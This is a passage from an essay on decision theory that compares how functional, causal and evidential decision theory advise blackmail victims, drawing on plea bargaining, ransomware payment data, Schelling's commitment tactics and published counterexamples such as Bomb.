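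A refuser who receives a letter can infer that the sender is fixed, because perfect predictors never threaten refusers. A payer learns nothing from the letter and should still put the chance of a fixed sender at s. If the predictors occasionally err, the refuser's inference is weaker but still strong. With 1 per cent of blackmailers fixed and the others wrongly threatening one refuser in 10,000, the probability that a threatened refuser faces a fixed blackmailer is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or about 99 per cent.

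Everyone agrees that one should pay a script, but she can soundly infer from the letter that a script sent it only if she doesn't act on that inference by paying. Suppose she is disposed to reason, "I am a refuser, so a predictor would have left me alone, so this is a script, so I will pay." Anyone who reasons like that on receiving a letter is a payer. The predictors will foresee this and threaten her too, so she can no longer tell from the letter that a script sent it.

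The letters are identical, so the victim must choose one answer for both kinds of blackmailer. If the demand is $300,000 and 1 per cent of blackmailers are fixed, a hundred people who refuse lose $1 million in total, all of it borne by the one who faces a fixed blackmailer, while a hundred who pay lose $30 million. Someone choosing beforehand, without knowing which of the hundred she will be, would therefore refuse, and FDT recommends that the person who faces the fixed blackmailer stick to that choice.

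If scripts and predictors send different letters, a victim can respond to them differently. The victim might pay on receiving a form letter addressed to "the account holder" but refuse a letter containing personal details that only a careful observer could know. Predictors would then gain by sending form letters too. As more of them did so, a smaller share of form letters would come from scripts, and at some point paying would no longer be the better response to a form letter.

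### A demand for one dollar

The smallest demand in the table matches an example that Schwarz uses against FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He stipulates that the blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably but not infallibly, so someone who follows FDT might still receive the demand. He also stipulates that you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so setting an example has no value.

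In October 2022 a commenter called James objected that Schwarz had misdescribed FDT. James took a fallible blackmailer to be one who, with some probability, threatens unconditionally. Against such a blackmailer, FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough, and the limit can be calculated from that probability. In James's example, the blackmailer threatens $100,000 in damage, and most people would refuse to pay $99,000 but would pay $1. By the rule above, FDT recommends paying the dollar if the chance that the blackmailer threatens a refuser is more than one in 100,000.

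Schwarz replied a few hours later. He agreed that FDT may recommend paying the dollar, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he said there is still a possible case in which the blackmailer is highly but not perfectly reliable and FDT recommends not paying. He asked whether James disagreed with that and, if not, where the major mistake was.

Both are right about what FDT recommends, but James's point weakens the example's intuitive appeal. Most people who feel sure that one should pay $1 to avoid ruin are probably imagining someone who might blackmail anyone, and FDT also recommends paying in that case. They are probably not imagining a blackmailer who threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz can answer that a counterexample only has to be possible, and that he stipulated extreme reliability. He could also use a larger demand, which would need much less reliability.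 If the demand is $300,000 and 1 per cent of blackmailers are fixed, a threatened refuser who follows FDT loses $700,000 more than she would have lost by paying. Fewer people will find it obvious that she should pay, but the objection has the same structure.

The remaining disagreement is about how to score a decision theory. James compares thought experiments to software tests. One writes the problem as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory passes if its strategy scores highest. On this view a vague example is a faulty test, and "the blackmailer is fallible" is vague until someone specifies what the blackmailer does instead of predicting correctly. Schwarz answers that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. A program that starts before the threats go out will score refusing higher whenever s is below c/D, while one that starts after the letter arrives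 will always score paying higher. Writing the problem as code makes the choice of starting point explicit but doesn't settle which one is correct.

Schwarz also suggests that someone designing an agent to resist blackmail could keep CDT but change the agent's goals, giving it enough pride that it would rather suffer the damage than submit. In the mixed population this can reproduce FDT's behaviour exactly. Suppose the agent counts the wounded pride of submitting as a loss of v, on top of the payment c. It pays when c + v is less than D, and if v equals (1 − s) × D, it pays exactly when c is less than s × D. With damage of $1,000,000 and 1 per cent of blackmailers fixed, the right amount of pride is worth $990,000. More pride would make the agent refuse scripts it ought to pay, while less would make it pay predictors it could have deterred. The designer would have to reset the amount whenever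 the damage or the mix of blackmailers changed. James objects instead that the proposal abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies.

### Scripts that survive because they work

So far we have taken the script as given, like the river. But most scripts are used by someone who would drop them if they stopped bringing in money. *Blackmail, continued* discusses a similar case. It suggests that American prosecutors routinely pile up charges carrying very long sentences so that defendants will plead guilty to something lesser and avoid a trial. For this to work, someone who turns down the offer must occasionally get the maximum. A defendant who announces that he will never accept a plea is therefore not safe from the threat, because he is the kind of defendant prosecutors need to make an example of.

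One commenter objected that whether this counts as blackmail depends on whether one thinks the charges are justified, but the structure is close enough to be useful. Another commenter described the prosecutor as a few lines of code: threaten multiple charges, then convict reasonably if the defendant pleads guilty and otherwise punish him as harshly as possible. Nothing a defendant signals about his principles changes what this code does. Somebody replied that prosecutors follow the script because it works, perhaps only in the sense that their bosses reward them for following it, and that the justice system is "not an unincentivisable rock". The first commenter accepted this but pointed out that the script would still work if only a few defendants refused to plead guilty. Either most defendants would have to refuse, or the resulting trials would have to hurt prosecutors noticeably.

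Trials take resources. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, ask how prosecutors can obtain pleas from nearly all defendants when they have the resources to try only a few. They compare the defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing one man with a single bullet. If the soldiers charged together, they would overpower him and lose at most one soldier. But he promises to shoot whoever charges first, so they all surrender.

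Suppose a prosecutor has 100 defendants and can try ten of them. Each can plead guilty and serve three years in prison, or refuse and risk ten years at trial, where conviction is certain. If all refuse, each has a 10 per cent chance of being tried and expects to serve one year. If all plead guilty, each serves three. But if 99 plead guilty, the one who refuses will certainly be tried and serve ten years, so each defendant who expects the others to plead guilty does better by pleading guilty too.

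A public list of priorities further strengthens the prosecutor's position. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar explain that the defendants at the top, accused of the worst crimes, know that the prosecutor has the resources to try them, so they plead guilty. She can then use the same resources against the next group, who plead guilty in turn, and so on down the list. Her threat is credible against each defendant, even though she could never try them all.

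The script is thus fixed with respect to any one defendant but responsive to the group as a whole, which affects what the theories recommend. A CDT defendant takes the other defendants' answers as given and pleads if he expects them to plead. An FDT defendant also considers how many of the others decide by the same procedure as he does, since their answers would change along with his. If a share r of the 100 defendants reason as he does and they all refuse, each has a 10/(100 × r) chance of trial, capped at one. Refusing is then better than pleading when r is above one third. An EDT defendant can reach the same conclusion without assuming that the others share his procedure, if his refusal is strong enough evidence that they will refuse.

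The forum post makes the same point about agents who follow updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT. If everyone followed it, everyone would refuse and prosecutors would stop making the threats. One commenter noted that ten such agents among a thousand who follow CDT are still vulnerable. It would help if the ten could prove that they follow UDT, but another commenter objected that if a prosecutor lets known refusers go, the other defendants may conclude that refusing works for anyone. She can spare the ten without encouraging the thousand to refuse only if the thousand understand that she can tell the two groups apart. A refuser's safety therefore depends partly on what the defendants who would give in believe.

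Defendants have occasionally made prosecutors change a fixed policy. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar repeat a story that a New York public defender told the legal scholar Albert Alschuler. Some prosecutors in the city had decided to treat forgery as a worse crime than robbery, found that forgery defendants would not plead guilty to felonies, and quickly gave up the idea. A Manhattan prosecutor told Alschuler that a general strike by defence lawyers would fail, because stiff sentences for the first few defendants would soon end it. The incentives favour the prosecutor's view, since a lawyer's duty is to the individual client, who usually does better by pleading. Even if a strike succeeded, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar expect that the state would respond to the loss of plea bargains by giving prosecutors more money or making trials cheaper.

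Ransomware gives some idea of how many victims have to refuse before a script stops being profitable. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) models the attacker's incentives and finds that attacks remain worthwhile as long as the chance of payment multiplied by the ransom exceeds the cost of an attack. Using a survey figure of 56 per cent for the share of victims who pay, it concludes that an attack would have to cost nearly 1.8 times the ransom to remove the incentive. This inverts the ratio, since by the paper's own inequality the incentive disappears once an attack costs 56 per cent of the ransom. But attacks usually cost far less than that, so the paper is right that attackers have little reason to stop.

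Recent figures support this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, the analysis firm Chainalysis found that the share of victims who paid fell from 63 per cent in 2024 to 29 per cent in 2025. Total revenue fell by 8 per cent to $820 million, though Chainalysis expected that figure to rise somewhat as it traced more payments. The number of victims rose by half, even though revenue per victim must have fallen by about a third or more. One year is too short to show that refusals have no deterrent effect, and the number of small independent groups was growing at the same time.

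Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes a scheme that one gang, CL0P, has run five times. The gang buys a way into a widely used piece of software, steals data from as many of its users as possible, and sends each of them a demand. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to such attacks, estimates that about a quarter of the 100 or more organisations in the first campaign, in 2021, paid a total of tens of millions of dollars, or roughly $1 million each. The means of entry reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, so one payment would have covered it even if every other victim had refused. Returns have fallen since then, but CL0P ran the scheme a fifth time in late 2025.

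## A victim who would refuse and is threatened anyway

If a fallible blackmailer mistakenly threatens a victim who would refuse, FDT still recommends refusing, even if she will never face another threat and her refusal will deter nobody. Critics' best-known counterexamples to FDT involve victims in this position.

### Three counterexamples

In Schwarz's example, a very reliable blackmailer makes a one-off demand for $1 and threatens ruin. Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on the figures. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and that the blackmailer threatens one refuser in ten million by mistake. Refusers then lose 10 cents on average, while payers lose $1. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even though the rare refuser who is threatened is ruined to save $1.

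Heighn's *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* quotes a case proposed by the blogger omnizoid and defends FDT against it. Each year, a blackmailer threatens to tell the whole world one person's most embarrassing secrets unless that person pays him a dollar. The chance that this person would refuse is one in a googol, or 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Heighn points out that the description doesn't explain why the blackmailer so rarely picks someone who would refuse. If he threatens people indiscriminately and almost everybody pays, he is a fixed blackmailer, and FDT recommends paying him too.

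That reading is hard to fit to a real population. If even one person among eight billion would refuse, a blackmailer who chose at random would pick that person once in eight billion times, far more often than once in a googol. So he must be avoiding refusers, in which case FDT recommends refusing.

MacAskill's case, called Bomb, has the same structure but no blackmailer. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated your choice and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict your behaviour again.

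CDT and EDT recommend taking Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your decision procedure chose Left, the simulation would have chosen it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb and no $100 to pay. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that this depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty box, its choice is no evidence of what you would do on seeing a bomb, and FDT also recommends Right. The case counts against FDT only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

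The table shows why FDT refuses in each case. It values a life, somewhat arbitrarily, at $10 million.

| Case | Cost of giving in | Harm from refusing | Chance that a refuser faces the harm | Refuser's average loss | FDT refuses unless the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dollar demand | $1 | $1 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 cents | $10 million |
| Googol blackmailer | $1 | $1 million | about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | $10⁻⁹⁴ | $10¹⁰⁰ |
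| Bomb | $100 | $10 million | 1 in 10²⁴ | $10⁻¹⁷ | $10²⁶ |

Even FDT recommends Right to someone who would not accept any risk of death to save $100, but that preference would also rule out crossing a road to reach a cheaper shop.

MacAskill argues that FDT's advice in Bomb violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a decision-maker who is certain which state of nature she is in, and how much utility each action would bring, should choose the action with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he says similar ones could cover people who are only nearly certain. Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to a blackmail victim who knows that the threat is genuine and that payment will end it.

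### The argument for paying

The critics' reasoning can be set out in four premises:

- The threat has arrived, and the victim knows it.
- Nothing she does now can make it the case that the threat never arrived.
- Whether an act is rational depends on how it compares with the other acts still open to her.
- Paying costs her c, and refusing costs her D, which is larger.

So she should pay. As Schwarz writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The argument doesn't require CDT, since EDT also recommends paying once the victim has read the letter.

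Defenders of FDT accept that c is smaller than D. Some say that victims who would refuse are threatened too rarely to matter, some deny that the victim can be sure the threat is real, and others reject the idea that rationality is about single acts.

### Almost no refuser gets the letter

In January 2019 a commenter called artifax argued that Schwarz's cases are either impossible or outweighed. If the blackmailer never errs, someone who would refuse can't receive a letter, so a theory can't be faulted for what it recommends in that case. If the blackmailer sometimes errs, refusing turns out badly less often than it turns out well.

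Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors all along, so nothing in the cases is impossible. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he thinks it is better to test which theory gets better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. He believes CDT usually does better on that test, though he said he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

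The researcher Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, compared the complaint about Bomb to that of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The bet was still a good one. But the person looking at the bomb still has a decision to make, unlike the gambler. A closer comparison is a gambler who has lost but hasn't yet paid, and whose opponent bets only with people she expects to pay. If a fair coin wins him $2 or loses him $1, being someone who pays is worth 50 cents per bet on average. This comparison doesn't settle whether the victim should refuse, because whether the gambler should hand over the dollar after losing is the same question.

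FDT's unwelcome advice isn't always limited to rare cases. In the stock-trading version of the blackmail problem, the demand is $100 million and the damage is $150 million. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens half of all refusers, refusing costs an average of $75 million, so FDT still recommends it. The half who are threatened each lose $50 million more than they would have lost by paying.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the blogger who proposed the googol case as omnizoid, gives an even clearer example in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9 per cent accurate wakes you only if she predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. If being awake is worth much more to you than a leg, FDT recommends cutting it off. Nearly everyone who follows this advice wakes up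 and has to cut off their leg, so a defender of FDT can't say that the situation hardly ever arises.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested a milder case of this kind, which Schwarz tidied up. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20. She would have paid him only $10 if she had worked out that FDT would recommend refusing a later request for some of it back. On Friday she asks him to return $9. FDT recommends returning it, because he then ends up with $11 instead of $10, even though he already has the $20. Returning the money seems odd but not mad, which suggests that much of the revulsion at Bomb and the severed leg comes from the size of the harm.

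The tiny error rates cause a different problem for the critics. A commenter on Heighn's post observed that someone who sees the bomb should think it far more likely that the note is false than that a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error has occurred. Similar doubts affect the choice of policy. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the predictor isn't as described and plants a bomb whatever you would do. If a life is valued at $10 million, a policy of taking Left then costs $1,000 on average, so FDT recommends paying $100 for Right, as it does whenever that chance is above one in 100,000.

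Hardly anyone could be that sure about a long-dead stranger. Readers who feel certain they should take Right may therefore be responding to a doubt that an FDT agent would share. Critics can stipulate that there is no doubt, but then they rely on intuitions about a degree of certainty nobody has experienced. The stock-trading case doesn't have this weakness, although its verdict is also less shocking.

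### Could the victim be the prediction?

Another reply is that the victim can't know the threat is real. In May 2020 a reader of Schwarz's post passed on an argument by the forum user dxu. The story never specifies whether "you" are the actual victim or the hypothetical one the blackmailer considered when making the forecast. According to dxu, someone who pays is almost certainly the actual victim, while someone who refuses is very probably the hypothetical one, since actual refusers hardly ever get letters.

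Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood dxu's point, but he found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

The reply can be taken literally if the blackmailer simulates the victim in such detail that the simulation is conscious, because the victim then can't tell whether she is the real victim or the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog has two objections. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious victim knows that she is real. And if a selfish victim were the simulation, she would have no reason to care what happened to the real one.

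A commenter on MacAskill's post, who was more comfortable with updateless decision theory than with its critics, conceded that the theory has trouble with selfishness. In Bomb, a person who cares only about herself can reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation will end as soon as she chooses. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right. Updateless theories avoid this conclusion by assigning value to whole histories of the world, without singling out anyone in them as "me". The commenter thought this acceptable for an AI that somebody is designing, but a real problem for humans, who plausibly do have selfish values.

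But suppose the victim does care about her real counterpart, and the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1 million in damage. He simulates each victim once and wrongly threatens one refuser in a million. A CDT victim who expects to pay should think she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, since a payer sees the letter once as each. Refusing would save $1,000 if she is the simulation and cost an extra $999,000 if she is real, so she pays. A CDT victim who expects to refuse should be almost certain that she is the simulation, so she does better by refusing.

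CDT therefore has two stable answers, and the chance of being in a simulation only gives the victim more reason to do what they already expected to do. An EDT victim refuses, by reasoning like Treutlein's on the XOR problem.

### Judging policies instead of acts

The last reply is that the loss is acceptable because it results from following a good policy. In Demski's version, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so it also covers the people who would take Left and find no bomb there, and Demski thinks they should count. On this view, anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to specify a process that reliably puts agents into it, and we should compare theories by how well agents who follow them do under that process.

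MacAskill objected with a sandwich example. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Choosing whatever looked best beforehand would mean eating avocado. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what the agent learns. The best policy before the tasting was "eat whichever I turn out to like", which now recommends hummus. This answers the objection. Following the best earlier policy and acting on the latest evidence usually lead to the same choice. They can differ when what the agent sees depends on how it would respond, as it does with a blackmailer who predicts the agent's response.

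MacAskill also questions whether FDT and CDT are rivals. What makes an act right may differ from the procedure that an agent should use to choose acts, just as a chess player wins by delivering checkmate but plays well by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He reads CDT and EDT as accounts of the right act and FDT, for the most part, as an account of the best procedure. He proposes "Global CDT", which applies causal reasoning to acts, characters, rules and anything else that can be evaluated. On this view, being disposed to refuse can be rational even though paying is the right act once the threat has arrived. A victim who refuses because of that disposition then acts irrationally.

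This is consistent, but a victim who agrees that paying is right and is still able to pay presumably will, and a good predictor will have foreseen it. To benefit from being a refuser, she needs a disposition strong enough to make her do what she considers wrong. Demski sees this as a point in FDT's favour. CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own theory, while FDT agents would keep theirs. MacAskill answers that the best procedure depends on the world, since nobody would want their child to follow FDT if people burned its followers at the stake.

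### The debate in 2026

Bentham's Bulldog revived the dispute in an essay on 29 June 2026. Much of the essay argues that FDT makes no definite recommendations, because nobody can say how one algorithm would differ if another had an impossible output. One of its other arguments can be restated as a case of blackmail. Suppose a gene goes with a readiness to pay in 99.9 per cent of people. One blackmailer threatens everybody who has the gene. Another simulates each person and makes the same mistakes, so both threaten the same people. FDT recommends paying the blackmailer who reads genes and, if the demand is large enough, refusing the one who runs simulations. Bentham's Bulldog finds it obvious that two methods that always give the same predictions should call for the same response.

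An FDT agent would say that the methods match only in the actual case. If her procedure had a different output, the simulation would change but her genes would not. That answer is coherent if such claims about impossible outputs have a definite meaning, but the essay denies that they do.

The essay also repeats the distinction between acts and dispositions, using the example of a highly reliable predictor who demands $100. Supporters of other theories can agree that, viewed from outside time, it is better to be someone who never gives in, while holding that once the demand has come, it is rational to pay $100 to save your life from ruin. FDT's supporters need an argument against drawing this distinction, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks that pointing to the money refusers save merely assumes that the distinction doesn't exist. The essay claims that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. It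 originally made an exception for Ben Levinstein, who co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares, but a correction explains that he doesn't accept it either.

Four days later, a defender of FDT recast Bomb as a ransomware attack. The predictor becomes an extortionist who can encrypt a company's data, the bomb becomes the encryption, and the $100 becomes the ransom. Unlike the predictor in Bomb, the extortionist loses something if the company refuses, for example through wasted effort or police attention, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company that follows FDT refuses, and once in a trillion trillion times it loses its data. On this view, the loss is ordinary, because good strategies in games often do badly in some branches.

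The new version makes FDT's advice feel more natural, since many people respect a company that won't pay criminals. But they respect it partly because refusing to pay discourages future attacks, an effect that the stipulations in Bomb rule out.

Macé describes a perfect predictor as a second player who observes the decision-maker's action and makes the best response to it, which gives the decision-maker the advantage of moving first. Game theorists often require a strategy to remain optimal from every point that play could reach. Demski notes that CDT's advice meets this requirement, and that FDT drops it to pick the strategy that is best from the start. A victim who has just opened a blackmail letter moved first only in the sense that the blackmailer could read her policy before sending it.

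*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another reply from July 2026, defends the claim that FDT agents do better. It compares agents only on fair problems, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and adds the requirement that the agent know the set-up. Bentham's Bulldog had described a predictor who gives $1 million to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The reply adds the opposite case, in which the predictor pays anyone who would take one box. If the two problems have equal weight, they cancel out, and FDT agents do better on the fair problems that remain.

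However, both the equal weights and the definition of fairness are assumptions. A commenter objected that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because it punishes people for choosing the causally more useful option. A forum post co-written by Jesse Clifton concludes more generally that the principle of using procedures which "perform well" gives little guidance about what to do.

### FDT as a theory of commitment

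Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to keep FDT's recommendations without claiming that following them is rational. LessWrong is the forum where much of this debate takes place. Everyone agrees that a person who could bind herself in advance to refuse a blackmailer who reliably predicts her should do so. Schmied proposes making a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it refuses the blackmailer, and takes the Left box in Bomb, out of loyalty to her past self, and she can admit that the act is irrational.

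This makes the refuser easier to understand, since people sometimes keep a resolution they would rather break. But a resolution isn't always binding. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* pointed out that someone who "commits" to washing the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. A reader of Schmied's post was willing to lose a few hundred dollars for the sake of a past self, but not to burn to death. If that reader is typical, most people can commit to refusing small demands, but a good predictor will know that they would give in to a terrible enough threat.

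Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent who makes such a commitment does not become an FDT agent. The two differ in the retro blackmail problem, where the blackmailer bases the prediction on a copy of the victim made before the victim could commit. Schmied answers that hardly anyone has predicted a person accurately enough, before the commitment, for the difference to matter. That seems right about people, but not about the trading system in the original problem, because the blackmailer has its source code.

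Another commenter was reluctant to give up the word "rational" and hoped for a theory on which one should always do what is rational. Schmied has some sympathy with this. In the summary of a series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Schmied treats the commitment reading as a starting point and says the full view needs metaphysical claims, which the series then defends.

Academic philosophers discuss a related question called resoluteness, which means sticking to a plan that conflicts with one's present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some proponents of these arguments distinguish, as MacAskill does, between evaluating actions and evaluating the procedures that lead to them. But they defend acting on a beneficial procedure even when doing so conflicts with one's preferences, whereas MacAskill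 calls the resulting act irrational.

### What remains in dispute

Both sides can agree that refusing is the better policy to adopt beforehand if the blackmailer is reliable enough, and that a victim who has received a genuine threat loses less by paying. Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests that CDT is about which act is most rational in a particular situation, while FDT is about which algorithm is most rational across all situations. If so, "rational" has two meanings, and neither theory refutes the other.

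When the victim had never thought about blackmail before the letter came, CDT still recommends paying and FDT still recommends refusing. The commitment reading gives her no reason to refuse, since she has no earlier promise to keep and making one now would only cost her money.

A victim who did resolve to refuse can face the same question if she receives the letter and finds that she is still free to pay. Some would say that she should pay because only her present options matter and she will lose less that way, while others would say that she should refuse because her answer was part of what the blackmailer predicted and refusers do better on average. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

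## A blackmailer who has bound itself in advance

A blackmailer can bind itself just as a victim can. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* states the principle that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory.

Schelling illustrates advance commitment with a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't get it cancelled. Schelling points out that the seller might offer the third party a small sum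 to release the buyer, since the third party will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

A blackmailer that gives up the option of backing down puts the victim in the seller's position. She can no longer hope that it will drop the threat to save k, so she compares c with D and pays. But if victims pay everyone who can't back down, people will arrange to be unable to back down. A river floods whether or not people buy sandbags, but a self-committed blackmailer is fixed because fixed blackmailers get paid.

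### The mayor and the crime boss

In a hypothetical town, a hypnotist can implant resolutions that nobody can break. A newly elected mayor has dark secrets, and the local crime boss knows them. If he threatens her and she pays, she loses 10 and he gains 20. If she refuses, he publishes the secrets, and she loses 100 and he loses 1. If he leaves her alone, neither gains or loses anything.

Each resolution works like a short program. The boss has two to choose from:

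- Selective: if the mayor's program would pay, threaten her; otherwise do nothing.
- Relentless: threaten her, and publish if she refuses.

The mayor also has two:

- Defiant: refuse every threat.
- Yielding: if the boss's program threatens whatever I do, pay; otherwise refuse.

| Boss's program | Mayor's program | Result | Mayor | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Defiant | No threat | 0 | 0 |
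| Selective | Yielding | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Relentless | Yielding | Threat and payment | −10 | +20 |
| Relentless | Defiant | Threat, refusal and publication | −100 | −1 |

Suppose the mayor goes first. On her first day in office she livestreams a session with the hypnotist and comes out defiant. The boss is still free to choose, and he would lose 1 by threatening her, so he leaves her alone.

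Now suppose the boss visits the hypnotist first. On election night he sends her a film of the session that made him relentless. She loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses, so she pays. Visiting the hypnotist herself the next morning would only commit her to losing 100.

If both visit the hypnotist before either learns of the other's visit, he threatens, she refuses, and they get the worst result for both. Schelling describes the same accident in a society where the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. The first firm offer wins when people bargain face to face, but if they bargain by letter and the vow takes effect on signing, both can sign before receiving the other's letter and be bound to incompatible prices.

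The order that matters is the order in which the two learn things. If the boss binds himself on Monday, the mayor binds herself on Tuesday and his film arrives on Wednesday, the boss committed first, but she learned of it too late for it to influence her. Leaving the film unopened doesn't help her unless he knew beforehand that she would leave it unopened.

The risk of crossing falls mostly on the mayor, because her resolution protects her only if the boss learns of it before he becomes relentless. This assumes that an unbound boss makes no threat, because she wouldn't believe it. If neither can see what the other has done, she gains nothing by becoming defiant when he is unbound and loses an extra 90 when he is relentless. He gains 20 by becoming relentless if she is still free and loses 1 if she isn't, so it is worthwhile whenever he puts the chance that she is free above one in 21.

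Victims can make it known early that they are unable to give in. Schelling mentions police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that they can't erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer concede anything. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks.

A mayor who yields does well against a boss who is already relentless, but a boss who knows her program will become relentless in order to be paid. A commenter on the forum post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* finds the same difficulty in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If you swerve for "HawkBot", a program that never swerves, your opponents will turn themselves into HawkBots, but if you refuse, you are more or less a HawkBot yourself and will crash when you meet another.

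Making both programs conditional doesn't solve the problem. If the boss's program begins by running the mayor's to see what she will do, and hers begins by running his, neither ever reaches a decision.

### What the three theories recommend

Once the mayor has watched the film, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, as they do against any fixed blackmailer.

FDT's recommendation depends on why he went to the hypnotist. If he first studied this particular mayor and concluded that she would pay a relentless boss, her decision procedure influenced his choice just as it influences a predictor's. He made the prediction earlier, before binding himself rather than before making the threat. Since she loses a tenth as much by paying as by refusing, FDT recommends refusing if he would have bound himself less than a tenth as often against a refuser as against a payer.

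If the boss had himself hypnotised because mayors in general pay, this mayor's own policy may have made no difference. With these payoffs, binding himself is profitable as long as more than one mayor in 21 would pay, so about 95 per cent of mayors would have to refuse before bosses stopped using hypnosis. A mayor who reasons differently from other mayors can't stop them by refusing, so FDT recommends that she pay. If most mayors reason as she does, their decisions change along with hers, and FDT may recommend that she refuse.

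### Yielding only to behaviour with independent causes

A common proposal in forum debates is to yield to behaviour fixed for independent reasons, but not to behaviour fixed to exploit people who yield. Under this rule, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder loosened by rain, but not one that an extortionist rolled down the hill because drivers swerve. Tenants can still pay their rent, because a landlord who evicts a non-payer wants the flat for somebody who will pay.

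A comment on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), explains that an agent that turns itself into a "rock with an ultimatum" can no longer respond to anything. But the agent had to decide to become a rock, and a victim's policy of refusal can deter it from making that decision.

To apply the rule, a victim must tell the two kinds of rock apart. Schelling thought that an observer can seldom be confident whether a visible tactic is calculated, intuitive or inadvertent, and a calculating blackmailer has good reason to hide the calculation. The comment answers that this concealment is self-defeating, because if most rocks used to be schemers, victims will suspect all rocks and refuse them all, and schemers will no longer gain by becoming rocks.

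Whether victims should go that far depends on the stakes. A victim who can't tell genuine rocks from imitators, and must either pay both or refuse both, faces the same choice as one who receives identical letters from scripts and predictors. She should refuse both only if the share of threats that come from genuine rocks is below c/D. That threshold is 10 per cent for the mayor and 0.1 per cent in the mechanical blackmail, where the demand is $1,000 and the threatened damage is $1,000,000. In the mechanical blackmail, if one apparent rock in 500 is genuine, the victim does better to pay them all, including the 499 imitators.

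The mayor has some clues about why a blackmailer bound himself. A commitment helps him only if she knows about it, so he has to tell her. If a boss films his own hypnosis and sends her a copy, she can be fairly sure he did it to make her give in. Delegation is harder to interpret. A messenger with no authority to bargain may refuse to budge for an innocent reason, such as wanting to keep the job. If the sender chose that messenger hoping she would give in, the rule has to apply to the sender rather than the messenger.

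It is also unclear what makes a cause independent. It might be the blackmailer's history or its expectations, and the two can come apart:

- One boss had himself hypnotised at twenty to carry out every threat he ever made, as a matter of family honour. He bound himself deliberately, but he never considered whether victims would pay, and their refusal wouldn't have stopped him.
- Another was born obstinate. A pill would cure him, but he doesn't take it because obstinacy brings in money. Nobody made him a rock, yet he would stop being one if victims stopped paying.

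In both cases the boss's expectations are a better guide than his history. The mayor should pay the first boss and, if enough victims will join her, refuse the second. But expectations can mislead too. Suppose all the crime families in a town have a custom of never backing down, whose origin nobody remembers, and the families without it went out of business long ago. No one in the surviving families ever expected to gain anything from the custom, but it would have died out if victims had refused. The right choice depends on whether the behaviour would still exist if victims like this one refused, and both history and expectations are only evidence about that.

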